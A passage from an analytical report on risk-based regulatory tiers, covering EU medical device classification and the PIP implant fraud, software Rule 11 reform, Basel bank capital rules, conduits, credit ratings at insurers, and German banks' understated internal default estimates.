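Self-classification also makes some mistakes hard to catch. A notified body can object if a manufacturer puts a Class IIb device in Class IIa. But a manufacturer that wrongly chooses Class I never has to contact a notified body, so the mistake may go unnoticed unless a national authority happens to check the product after it goes on sale.

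### The PIP breast implants

A high risk class does little to protect patients if the certifier cannot see what the manufacturer is really making. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants with a certificate from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. The implants were in Class IIb until 2003, when the Commission moved all breast implants to Class III. *MDR Classification Rules*, a guide from the notified body BSI, also lists breast implants in Class III under the 2017 regulation.

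PIP's technical file described a medical-grade gel, but for years the company filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for use in the body. It continued to do so after the move to Class III. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court later sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

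TÜV Rheinland had examined PIP's quality system and, once the implants were in Class III, their design file. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a German patient's case against the certifier. According to the judgment, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

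The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. For example, a firm that sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. An auditor who finds invoices for only 5 tonnes of approved gel knows something is wrong.

The court held that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits or examine devices or business records, though they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it too. But a firm that knew the date of each visit ran little risk of detection. Moving the implants to a higher class gave PIP more paperwork but barely raised that risk.

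The 2017 regulation dealt with both weaknesses. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. For Class III devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials matches the number of finished devices.

### Software and Rule 11

The 2017 regulation also moved most medical software into a higher class. The 1993 directive it replaced had a catch-all rule that put any powered device not covered elsewhere in Class I, and most stand-alone software ended up there. *A forensic dissection of revised classification Rule 11*, an analysis by the law firm Bristows, notes that this happened even when the software could greatly affect a patient's health. This is an example of drift, since software had come to be used for more medical work while the rule stayed the same.

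Rule 11 of the 2017 regulation classifies software by the decisions that people make with its help. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if such a decision may cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if the decision may cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if a change in vital signs could put the patient in immediate danger. Very little software stays in Class I. Bristows's examples are an app that supports conception and one that helps people with a communication disorder. Sidley (2019), another law firm, called the higher classes for software "undoubtedly the biggest change" in the new regulation.

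Official guidance from 2019 softens Rule 11 by interpreting it alongside a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The grid is based on how serious the patient's situation is and how much the medical decision depends on the software.

| Patient's situation | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives the decision | Software informs the decision |
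|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa* |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa* | IIa* |

The table shows the EU classes. An asterisk marks software in the lowest of the forum's four categories, which would correspond to Class I.

In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed a new Rule 11 that would put much of this grid into law. Medical software would be in Class I by default, but the listed exceptions cover all three rows of the table, including anything for a "non-serious situation". Bristows concludes that all software covered by the rule would keep its current class.

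The Johner Institute, a consultancy, places an app that helps doctors choose chemotherapy drugs and calculate the dose in Class I under the old directive, so its maker could have sold it without any outside check. Because a wrong dose can kill, the consultancy places the same app in Class III under the 2017 version of Rule 11.

Under the proposed text, the same code could fall into any of three classes, depending on how the maker described the app. If the calculated dose counts as treatment in a critical situation, the app belongs in Class III. If the dose only "drives" the oncologist's decision, the app belongs in Class IIb, and if it "informs" that decision, in Class IIa. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, an industry position paper, argues that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation.

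Makers can already try this argument under the 2019 guidance, but the proposal would give it a firmer legal basis. In the United States, Cytori likewise described its devices' intended use broadly to try to qualify for a lighter regulatory route, and the FDA refused. In Europe, a notified body chosen by the maker would decide first. However, none of the three readings would return the app to Class I.

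### Is software now in too high a class?

Many software makers think the proposal does too little. Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, argues that the exceptions leave Class I almost unusable. GAIA, a German software maker, argues in a letter to the health ministry, *Urgent technical adjustment to MDR Annex VIII, Rule 11* (2026), that the Commission's draft is inconsistent with its stated ambition.

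They have a point where the possible harm is small. An app that suggests creams for mild acne is in Class IIa under the current rule and would stay there under the new one. Its maker must pay a notified body, although a bad suggestion would rarely do more harm than leaving the acne untreated. The Commission apparently did not intend this. *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Nada Alkhayat, a Commission policy officer, said in a talk that one aim was to avoid higher classes for software with limited effects on patients. Alkhayat admitted that it was "very complicated" to turn the grid into legal language, and invited suggestions.

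Bristows' more basic objection is that classification under Rule 11 depends on how bad an outcome could be and hardly at all on how likely it is. Suppose one app gives fatal advice once in a thousand uses and another once in a hundred million. Read literally, the current rule puts both in Class III, because either "may cause" death. The proposal instead refers to "a risk of causing" harm, which might bring in probability, but Bristows doubts that this will change much. A rule that accounted for probability would fit the actual risk better, but someone would have to estimate that probability before the app went on sale. That would most likely be the maker, who would save money by estimating low.

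The move to higher classes caused delays. The law firm Osborne Clarke says Rule 11's broad wording put many programs in a higher class than expected. Few notified bodies had approval under the new regulation when it took effect in 2021, and those that did had little experience with software, because makers had previously certified most of it themselves. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications for devices of all kinds and issued 1,990 certificates, according to figures the Commission published when it proposed extending the deadline for older devices. Certification commonly took more than a year. The EU has since extended the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's class, and the number of notified bodies has grown to 51.

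The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) finds that the 2017 rules benefited patients through stronger safety requirements, but that the costs were disproportionate, especially for small firms and makers of niche products. It also reports that fewer devices were available. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025), which summarises the proposed reform, puts the amount the whole reform would save at €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs. The total is about 2% of the roughly €170 billion European market.

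This is good evidence that certification was slow and expensive, but weaker evidence that software is in the wrong class. A shortage of certifiers would cause a queue even if every product were in the right class. A better test would compare the harm that Class I software did under the old directive with the cost of certifying it. But Europe had no consolidated safety statistics in those years, and the evaluation acknowledges that limited data made it hard to weigh costs against benefits.

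The Commission also decided against a formal impact assessment because it saw no viable alternatives to its measures. Of the 427 responses to its call for evidence, 260 came from companies or business associations and one came from a consumer organisation. Businesses know their own costs best, but they have less reason to report harm that might result from putting a device in a lower risk class.

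### Objections to looser checks

The reform would also loosen the checks themselves, which worries consumer groups. Notified bodies would make unannounced visits only when safety data raised concerns or an authority asked for one. They could audit firms with good records every two years instead of every year, and certificates would no longer be limited to five years. Some Class III devices with "well-established" technology could go on sale without a review of their own technical files. Makers of such devices would also be exempt from having materials compared with finished products, the kind of check that might have exposed PIP.

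BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, argues in *Revision of the EU medical devices regulations* (2026) that the combined effect of the changes would be a step backwards. It wants notified bodies to keep making surprise visits without needing a specific reason. The PIP case supports this, because inspectors went to the factory over concerns about implants that had already ruptured inside patients. BEUC acknowledges reports of shortages and withdrawn products, but says nobody clearly understands the causes.

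BEUC also opposes wider use of equivalence. An implant manufacturer can already avoid a clinical trial by showing that its device is equivalent to another. If a rival makes the other device, the manufacturer needs a contract that gives it full access to the rival's technical documents. The Commission would relax these conditions and accept "similar" materials where the law now requires the same ones. That would bring Europe closer to the American route through which the ASR hip reached patients.

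The Commission argues that auditors are scarce and should spend less time on firms with good records. It would also have experts from the Commission and other member states help supervise the notified bodies. That might deal with lenient certifiers, which moving a device to a higher risk class cannot do. However, a well-supervised certifier could still miss a fraud like PIP's if it announces its visits.

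The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies with a financial interest in certification, warned on 3 December 2026 that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. It was responding to a vote that day in the European Parliament's health committee. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a June progress report. In June, national governments broadly supported the reform but had not agreed on a common position, and several were cautious about the cumulative effect of the simplifications. Parliament and the governments must agree on a single text before the law changes. Until then, the 2017 version of Rule 11 applies and the chemotherapy app stays in Class III.

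## Bank capital under fixed risk weights and credit ratings

The first international rule on bank capital set its risk tiers by a few facts that anyone could check, mainly who had borrowed the money and for how long. The tiers depended much less on description than Europe's classes for medical software, which can depend on the maker's choice of words. Banks seldom needed to misreport the facts about their loans, because they could lawfully arrange their business around them.

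### The 1988 formula

Capital is the funding a bank gets from its shareholders, including the profits it has kept, and it absorbs losses first. A bank that funds £100 million of loans with £92 million of deposits and £8 million of capital can lose £8 million before its depositors are at risk. Shareholders often prefer less capital, because the same profit on a smaller investment is a higher return. Deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue also let risky banks borrow cheaply.

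The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), usually called Basel I, set a common minimum for international banks. The Committee consisted of central banks and supervisors from twelve countries. For each asset, the formula is

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount

and a bank adds up the results.

| Risk weight | Main assets | Capital for £100 million |
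|---|---|---|
| 0% | Cash; debt of governments in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries; other governments' debt in their own currency, if the bank also borrowed in that currency | None |
| 20% | Loans to banks in OECD countries; loans of up to a year to other banks | £1.6 million |
| 50% | Home mortgages | £4 million |
| 100% | Loans to companies and most other assets | £8 million |

The Committee admitted to "some broad-brush judgements" and warned banks not to price loans by the weights. But it preferred weights to a plain ratio of capital to total assets, partly because a plain ratio discourages banks from holding safe assets, which earn little.

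Suppose a bank has lent £10 million to a supermarket chain and £10 million to a property developer. Both are companies, so the flat risk weight requires £800,000 of capital for each loan. After funding costs and expected losses, the bank earns £50,000 a year on the supermarket loan and £200,000 on the developer's, a return on capital of about 6% and 25% respectively. The bank therefore does best by selling the supermarket loan and keeping the developer's. It can do this while obeying the rule and reporting everything truthfully, and its capital ratio will look as strong as before. If the rule had required £200,000 for the supermarket loan and £2 million for the developer's, the returns would have been 25% and 10%.

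Some of the best evidence for this behaviour comes from American life insurers, which had a similar schedule of capital charges for bonds. Until 2021, every bond rated from AAA down to A− carried the same charge. The economists Bo Becker and Victoria Ivashina found that insurers favoured the higher-yielding, riskier bonds within each band, according to *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026).

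### Credit lines of 364 days

Basel I also covered promises to lend. A bank first multiplied the promised amount by a conversion factor of 50% if the promise ran for more than a year and zero otherwise. A £100 million credit line to a company therefore needed £4 million of capital if it lasted two years and none if it lasted 364 days. The Committee used the length of a promise as a proxy for its risk, and considered the risk of shorter promises too small to require capital.

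The 364-day credit line became a standard product. Treasury & Risk's *A Little Basel Changes the Taste* (2005) describes banks using these lines as loss leaders to attract large corporate customers. A company could renew its line each year and rely on it for a decade, although a nervous bank could refuse the next renewal. The bunching is visible without statistics because the contract ends just inside the limit.

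Basel II, the Committee's 2004 revision, raised the factor for short lines to 20%, still less than half the factor for long ones. Banks kept writing 364-day lines. Mondaq's *Implications of an Early Extension of a 364-Day Credit Facility*, a law firm's briefing, reports that lenders increasingly offer 364-day loans with an option to extend for another 364 days. The final Basel III rules remove the difference between lines shorter and longer than one year. According to Clifford Chance's *Implementing Basel 3 final* (2026), the standard factor for both becomes 40%, so the £100 million line will need £3.2 million of capital however long it lasts. Lines that the bank can cancel at any time will have a factor of only 10%, which gives banks a new reason to make lines cancellable.

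### Securitisation that left the risk with the bank

In securitisation, a bank sells loans to a separate company, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. If the investors take over the risk, the rules rightly require the bank to hold less capital. David Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve, described in 2000 how banks could get this reduction while keeping most of the risk.

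Suppose losses on £100 million of company loans almost never exceed £4 million. The bank moves the loans to a vehicle, which sells £96 million of securities to investors. The bank keeps the remaining £4 million, which bears all losses until it is used up. Even if the regulator requires a pound of capital for every pound the bank keeps, its capital requirement falls from £8 million to £4 million, although it still bears nearly all the likely losses.

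Before the financial crisis of 2007–9, banks did something similar on a huge scale with vehicles called conduits. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied almost all of them, using reports from the rating agency Moody's. A conduit typically bought assets that matured in three to five years and paid for them with commercial paper, debt that it had to renew every 30 days or less. Investors bought the commercial paper because a bank guaranteed it.

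The capital a bank had to hold depended on the type of guarantee. A "credit guarantee" obliged the bank to repay investors whatever happened to the assets, and regulators required as much capital for it as if the bank held the assets itself. A "liquidity guarantee" obliged the bank to repay only if the assets were not in default. Regulators took this to cover a temporary shortage of cash and, before 2004, generally required no capital for it.

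Banks defined default so narrowly that investors could generally get their money back before an asset met the definition. For example, an asset might count as in default only once a rating agency had downgraded it below investment grade, which usually takes months. Investors who heard bad news could refuse to renew their commercial paper within weeks, and the bank then had to pay them in full.

After the Enron scandal, American accountants moved to put conduits on banks' balance sheets, but regulators decided in 2004 that the assets would still not count towards capital requirements. Instead, they applied a 10% conversion factor to the short-term liquidity guarantees that banks gave conduits. A bank needed $0.8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans in a conduit, compared with $8 million for the same loans on its own books. Conduits' commercial paper with liquidity guarantees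 from commercial banks grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007.

Because growth after a rule change could be a coincidence, Acharya and colleagues also compared 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. Banks with less equity relative to total assets sponsored more liquidity-guaranteed paper. A one-standard-deviation increase in the equity ratio was associated with a fall in this exposure equal to about 10% of the bank's equity, compared with an average exposure of 25%. If thinly capitalised banks were simply more willing to take risks, they should also have sponsored more conduits with credit guarantees, which gave investors almost the same protection but did not reduce capital requirements. The study found no such pattern. Spain and Portugal required the same capital whether the assets were in a conduit or on the balance sheet, and their banks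 sponsored no conduits.

On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that had invested in mortgage securities, and many investors stopped renewing conduits' paper. Every investor with a liquidity guarantee was repaid in full, and only 2.5% of all conduit paper defaulted by the end of 2008. The banks bore the losses, which Acharya and colleagues estimated at $68 billion to $204 billion by assuming a loss rate of 5% to 15%, not from the banks' accounts. The banks' exposure is more certain. Citigroup sponsored $93 billion of paper and had $91 billion of core capital, while the Dutch bank ABN Amro sponsored $69 billion and had $31 billion of core capital.

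### The zero weight for government debt

Banks had to build conduits to escape the capital charge on risky assets, but the rule set the charge on government bonds at zero. The usual justification is that a government can always print its own currency to repay its debts. Inflation may then make the money worth less, but the bank gets back the sum it was promised.

This justification fails in the euro area, where no single government can print euros. EU rules nevertheless gave every member state's euro debt a weight of zero. The 1988 Basel agreement mentions the European Community's commitment to treat all its members' governments alike. A bank could therefore hold €100 million of Greek government bonds with no capital against them, while a loan of the same size to a profitable German engineering firm required €8 million of capital.

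In March 2012, private investors had to accept a 53.5% cut in the face value of their Greek bonds. The bank in the example would have lost €53.5 million on an asset that the rule treated like cash. Losses on the bonds wiped out most of the capital of Greece's largest banks and badly damaged the two largest in Cyprus. Acharya and colleagues note that the ratio of equity to total assets had shown this danger, but the risk-weighted ratio had not, because the bonds added nothing to risk-weighted assets.

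Banks did not have to game the rule, because the zero risk weight on these government bonds was itself miscalibrated. The governments that wrote it into the rule could borrow more cheaply as a result. The zero weight was not the only reason banks held so many of the bonds. The European Central Bank accepted them as security for loans, the yields were attractive once the crisis began, and some governments pressed their own banks to buy.

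Correcting the weight is hard because a charge that rose whenever a government got into trouble would force banks to sell its bonds at the worst moment, which could bankrupt the government. The Basel Committee discussed higher weights in 2017 but could not agree on a change. Basel III does require core capital of at least 3% of total exposure, regardless of the risk weights. Under that rule, the bank with €100 million of Greek bonds would need at least €3 million of core capital against them.

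### Did the weights restrain banks?

The weights influenced lending in the intended direction. In the early 1990s, as Basel I took effect, American banks cut their lending to companies, which carried a 100% weight, and bought government bonds, which carried a zero weight. A recession was reducing demand for loans at the same time, and economists disagreed about how much of the shift the rule had caused. Large banks' capital ratios also rose after 1988, but a bank can raise its ratio by raising more capital or by lending less, and the increase alone does not show which happened. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues examined the two separately in a review for the Committee, along with whether banks moved to riskier assets within the same weight.

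The absence of conduits in Spain and Portugal is better evidence that a capital charge can work. The failure elsewhere came more from one exemption than from the idea of weighting assets by risk.

### Credit ratings as tiers

The supermarket and the developer could share a weight because Basel I did not distinguish between companies. The Committee responded by using credit ratings, the grades that private agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's give to borrowers and securities. A proposal that the Reserve Bank of India republished called for lower weights for strong companies and weights above 100% for some weak ones. Under the standard version of Basel II, a company rated AA had a weight of 20% and one rated B had 150%. An unrated company had 100%, so a bank sometimes needed less capital to lend to a weak company if the company had no rating. Large banks could use their own models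 instead (see "Bank capital when banks estimate their own risk").

American regulators tied capital requirements for securitisations to credit ratings earlier, from 2002. A bank needed $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of mortgages, but only $1.6 million to hold the same amount of AAA-rated mortgage-backed securities. These securities were safer than the underlying loans if other investors took the first losses and the rating agency had correctly judged how large those losses could be. If the agency was too optimistic, the banking system held much the same housing risk as before with 60% less capital.

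The issuer of a security usually chose the rating agency and paid its fee, much as a European device maker chooses and pays its notified body. A buyer would normally object to an inflated rating because it hides risk. But a bank or insurer that bought the security for its low capital charge also benefited from the rating, so nobody in the transaction had a strong interest in a lower one. In *Ratings Reform* (2011), the law professor Coffee wrote that few disinterested observers doubted that inflated ratings and conflicts of interest had made the 2008 crisis worse. Gschossmann and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Merrill and others, which found that life insurers had used structured securities for regulatory arbitrage before the crisis.

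Ratings had other faults that would have existed without capital rules. The agencies' models gave too little weight to the possibility of a nationwide fall in US house prices, and a small error about the mortgages could become a large error about the securities built from them. Issuers can also inflate ratings by shopping among agencies, even when every agency is honest. A notch is the step between neighbouring grades, such as A and A−. If three agencies make independent, unbiased errors with a standard deviation of one notch, an issuer that publishes only the highest of the three ratings will on average get a grade about 0.85 notches too high. Capital rules raised the reward for a good grade, but it is hard to say how much of the ratings inflation before 2008 they caused.

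In 2010, Congress ordered federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. Insurance companies answer to the states, which kept them.

### Private ratings at American life insurers

In 2021 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the states' insurance rules, replaced its six risk tiers for bonds with 20 to stop insurers from favoring the riskiest bonds in each tier. The basic capital charge on $100 million of bonds had been $390,000 for both AAA and A− ratings. It fell to $160,000 for AAA and rose to $1.02 million for A−.

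The reform did not distinguish between public ratings and private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer or a small group of investors. Insurers say they use private ratings to protect confidential information. Drexler and Polacek (2026) report in *Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, that life insurers' holdings of privately rated investments grew tenfold from 2017 to 2025, to $478 billion. Smaller agencies issue most private ratings. According to International Monetary Fund figures quoted in Institutional Investor's *Study Says Life Insurers May Need $4.5B More Capital*, specialised agencies rated about 2,000 private securities in 2019 and 7,000 in 2023, while the number rated by the three largest agencies stayed at roughly 1,000.

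Gschossmann and colleagues compared privately and publicly rated bonds from the same issuer in the same year, because privately rated bonds come from riskier borrowers on average. The privately rated bonds had capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower, roughly the difference between a BBB bond and one just below investment grade. Yields were about the same for both groups, so investors did not seem to consider the privately rated bonds safer.

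The study then measured how much each insurer's charges would have risen if it had kept its 2020 portfolio. Insurers facing larger increases moved further into privately rated bonds. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the reform raised the share of these bonds by 0.77 percentage points, when the average share had been 1.57%. The effect was strongest at insurers with little spare capital. Judged by ratings, the reform made the more exposed insurers' portfolios safer. Correcting for inflated private ratings leaves about half of that improvement, so the finer tiers achieved part of their purpose.

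Drexler and Polacek confirm the shift and find that large insurers that stood to lose from the reform began buying more privately rated bonds as early as 2018, soon after the NAIC proposed it. Gschossmann and colleagues' data start only at the end of 2020, so their estimate of the shift's size may miss the earliest part of the response. New privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more than comparable publicly rated ones, partly because they were hard to sell, a risk that ratings aren't meant to measure. Judged by later defaults, the private ratings were about one notch too high overall and three notches too high among investment-grade bonds.

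A report by the NAIC compared the grades its analysts had given 109 securities with the private ratings those securities later received. The private ratings were better for nearly all of them, by 2.74 notches on average, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. Better ratings reduce the capital an insurer must hold. But insurers have little reason to switch to a worse private rating, so these securities probably exaggerate the gap for private ratings in general. The NAIC withdrew the report in May 2025 after what the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* describes as a strong backlash from private capital groups and newer rating agencies.

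The dispute resumed in 2026 over *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a paper by Xuelin Li, Simon Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School. It found that insurers were twice as likely to write down a privately rated bond as a publicly rated one with the same grade, although agencies downgraded the private ones less often. Replying for KBRA, one of the main agencies in the private market, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) object that a write-down is an accounting decision, not a default, and that the study counts a one-dollar loss the same as a loss of millions. They also point out that its strongest results concern bonds below investment grade, about 10% of the privately rated total, whereas its capital estimate assumes that every private rating is two notches too high. Even that estimate, about $4 billion, is only 0.5% of the industry's capital.

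KBRA earns fees from these ratings, but its criticism of write-downs is reasonable. The claim that the problem lies mainly below investment grade looks weaker since September, when Drexler and Polacek used actual defaults and found more inflation among investment-grade bonds. The point about scale is harder to dismiss, because even the larger saving estimated by Gschossmann and colleagues, $7 billion to $8 billion, is only about 1% of the industry's capital. However, the risk is unevenly spread. At the end of 2024, six insurers had private ratings on more than half of their bonds.

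Regulators have tightened the rules in stages. Since 2024, an insurer that cannot supply the agency's written reasons for a private rating has had to treat the bond as if rated CCC, far below investment grade. The NAIC also gave its analysts the power, starting in January 2026, to challenge ratings. KBRA's *Private Credit* reported a delay, but NAIC minutes from later in the year record that the power is now operational. The analysts can ask to set a rating aside only if it differs from their own by at least three notches. A bond they consider BBB with a private rating of A−, two notches higher, would keep its lower capital charge.

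## Bank capital when banks estimate their own risk

Basel II's standard formula used credit ratings to set risk weights for corporate loans, so it could not distinguish between unrated companies. In a large sample of German corporate borrowers, only 0.1% had a rating, and nearly all the borrowers got the same 100% weight as under Basel I. The Basel Committee therefore gave large banks the option of estimating each borrower's probability of default and entering it into a formula that produced the risk weight. Banks that did this assessed their borrowers' risk themselves, on a continuous scale instead of in a few broad tiers.

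### Why the Committee accepted banks' own estimates

A bank that lends to a company sees its accounts, knows its managers and has a commercial reason to work out whether it will repay. No regulator could collect as much information on every borrower. Using the bank's own risk estimate was also expected to remove the incentive, created by fixed weights, to sell safer loans, such as one made to a supermarket, and keep riskier ones, such as one made to a property developer. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) adds that regulators hoped the process would improve banks' models and their communication with supervisors.

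Banks needed permission to use the new approach. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and the supervisor examined the model before it could affect the bank's capital requirement. The bank then had to check the model against actual defaults every year. Banks using the "foundation" version of the approach estimated only the probability of default, while those using the "advanced" version also estimated how much they would lose after a default.

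All this was expensive, so the Committee set the formula to require slightly less capital on average than the standard approach, and only the largest banks applied.

A continuous scale has no line for loans to bunch beside, but a lower estimate saves capital on almost every loan.

### The risk-weight formula

For a loan to a large company, Basel II's formula was

K = 1.06 × LGD × (D − PD) × m

risk weight = 12.5 × K

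where

D = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

R = 0.12 × (1 + e^(−50 × PD))

m = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

The symbols have these meanings:

- K is the capital required per euro lent. Multiplying it by 12.5 turns it into a risk weight, because capital is 8% of risk-weighted assets and 12.5 × 8% = 1.
- PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year.
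- D is the same borrower's probability of default in a year so bad that only one in 1,000 is worse.
- LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. The foundation version fixed it at 45% for ordinary unsecured loans.
- N is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the chance that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value. G is its inverse.
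- R measures how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the general economy. It runs from 0.24 for the safest borrowers down to 0.12 for the riskiest.
- M is the loan's maturity in years, with a standard value of 2.5. The factor m, which depends on M and b, raises the charge on longer loans, because a borrower can weaken long before it defaults.
- The number e is about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm.
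- The factor 1.06 was an adjustment to keep the total capital in the banking system roughly unchanged.

The bank should cover an ordinary year's losses from the interest it charges, so the formula subtracts PD from D and requires capital only for the extra losses of a terrible year.

Suppose a company's true probability of default is 0.38% and the bank reports a figure 25% lower.

| Step | True estimate | Reported estimate |
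|---|---|---|
| PD | 0.38% | 0.285% |
| R | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| D | 8.33% | 6.97% |
| LGD × (D − PD) | 3.58% | 3.01% |
| m | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| K | 5.19% | 4.49% |
| Risk weight | 64.9% | 56.1% |

On a loan of €10 million, the lower estimate reduces the required capital from about €519,000 to €449,000. The curve is steepest for safe borrowers, so cutting a strong company's estimate by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the required capital more than the same cut to a weak company's estimate.

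### One company, two banks

Banks' risk estimates are hard to test because a low estimate may simply mean that the borrower is safe. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) addressed this problem by using Germany's gradual introduction of the rules. Supervisors could not examine every model at once, so for several years the same bank had some portfolios under the new approach and others waiting for approval. Banks reported default probabilities for both, but the estimates determined capital only in the approved portfolios.

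A machine-tool maker might have loans from two banks, one in an approved portfolio and the other in a portfolio still awaiting approval. Both banks are estimating the chance that the same company defaults, and loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all. Their estimates should therefore be close, whatever the terms or collateral of each loan.

The study used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, from 2008 to 2012. It covered the 45 banks that adopted the new approach, with about 297,000 yearly observations of their loans. For the same company in the same year, the reported probability of default was 22% to 29% lower on loans where it determined the capital requirement. The gap remained with controls for differences between banks in each year.

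Comparing the estimates with actual defaults shows a similar pattern. In approved portfolios, banks predicted that 1.8% of loans would default within a year, and 2.6% did. In the waiting portfolios, the same banks predicted 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. Forecasts for approved portfolios stayed too low through the recovery, so a recession could explain only the early underestimates.

Banks understated default risk most on the loans where doing so saved the most capital. In the quarter of approved loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. If the capital formula had used actual default rates, an unsecured €100 loan in this group would have needed €6.10 of capital instead of €1.90. In the riskiest quarter, the requirement would have risen only from €13.50 to €14.30. Behn and colleagues calculate that capital for the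 unsecured part of the loans across all approved portfolios would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher.

That figure is much larger than the matched comparison would imply. For a typical company with a reported default probability of 0.38%, correcting a 22% to 29% understatement raises capital by only 12.5% to 17.5%. The €34.7 billion is based on actual defaults, and €24.4 billion of it comes from the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates. Sorting loans by their estimates exaggerates the problem in that quarter, because honest mistakes that were too low end up there. But the errors did not cancel out over the whole sample, as honest mistakes should. The 76% is best treated as a rough estimate for one five-year period, and the matched comparison is the stronger evidence that the rule changed what banks reported.

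### Did the banks know?

Banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer. The average interest rate was 8.8% in approved portfolios and 7.9% in waiting ones, and approved portfolios also had higher rates when the study compared loans to the same company in the same period. A bank that believed its own low risk estimate would have little reason to charge more. However, the register doesn't record interest rates, so the researchers worked them out from repayment patterns and companies' total interest payments, which they could do for only 11,759 observations.

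The gap came from new loans, not from banks marking down the risk of old loans once a portfolio won approval. When a company's existing loan relationship moved to the new approach, its reported probability of default did not change significantly. Under the new approach, banks' estimates understated 2009 defaults by 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. For 2010 defaults, the difference was about one percentage point. Loans under the standard approach showed no such difference.

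A supervisor would notice if a bank suddenly cut its risk estimates for hundreds of existing borrowers. But a new loan has no earlier estimate to compare with, and part of the assessment rests on judgments, such as how good the company's management is. A loan officer who hears that a company is about to lose its best customer may leave that out. The approved model then produces an estimate that is too low, even though no one has altered the model. Behn and colleagues stress that they are not alleging outright fraud.

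Annual checks against actual defaults are also a weak safeguard. Suppose a bank has lent to 1,000 companies, each with a true default probability of 0.38%, and reports 0.285% for all of them. It predicts about three defaults a year, but about four companies default on average. If the supervisor challenges a model only when the model gave less than a 5% chance of that many defaults, at least seven companies must default in a year to prompt a challenge. That happens in about one year in eleven, even if defaults are independent. Real defaults cluster in recessions, which gives the bank a plausible excuse for a bad year. The German supervisors also examined models one at a time and did not see the interest rates, whereas the researchers could pool every bank's loans.

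### Explanations other than gaming

The most plausible innocent explanation is a winner's curse. The most optimistic bank may offer the best terms and win the loan, so the register would contain mostly optimistic estimates even if no bank deliberately understated risk. Much the same happens when an issuer shops among honest rating agencies. This would also explain why new loans drove the gap. But an optimistic bank should win business by charging less, and these banks charged more. Still, the study's evidence does not rule out some effect of this kind.

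The evidence also counts against the possibility that banks submitted their most flattering models for approval first. Supervisors approved models largely on the quality of their data and predictions, and the approved models were slightly better at predicting which borrowers would default. These models ranked companies well by risk but underestimated the overall level of risk. Early selection would also not explain why loans made just before and just after the reform differed.

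Risk weights were lower and losses higher under the advanced version, which left more to the bank, than under the foundation version. This is some evidence against another suggestion, that rigid rules stopped banks from correcting their models, since banks with more freedom should then have done better. The comparison is weaker than the others because the differences were often not statistically significant once the researchers applied their strictest controls.

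The understatement varied with banks' incentives, which is harder to explain innocently. Among approved loans, banks with little capital reported lower default probabilities than banks with plenty for the same company in the same year. At banks with capital ratios above 16.7%, the understatement disappeared and even reversed. Banks that depended more on lending income also reported lower figures, while larger banks in the group understated less.

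The reform also shifted lending towards the banks that adopted the new approach, which increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the standard one. Some of that credit was probably useful, and Behn and colleagues do not try to weigh it against the reduction in capital. But small banks could not afford the models, so the capital savings went to large banks, whose failure would do the most damage.

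### Evidence from other countries and from trading

Mariathasan and Merrouche followed 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010 and compared each bank's ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets before and after regulators approved the bank's risk models. The ratio fell by 2.9 percentage points, enough to raise the average bank's capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points.

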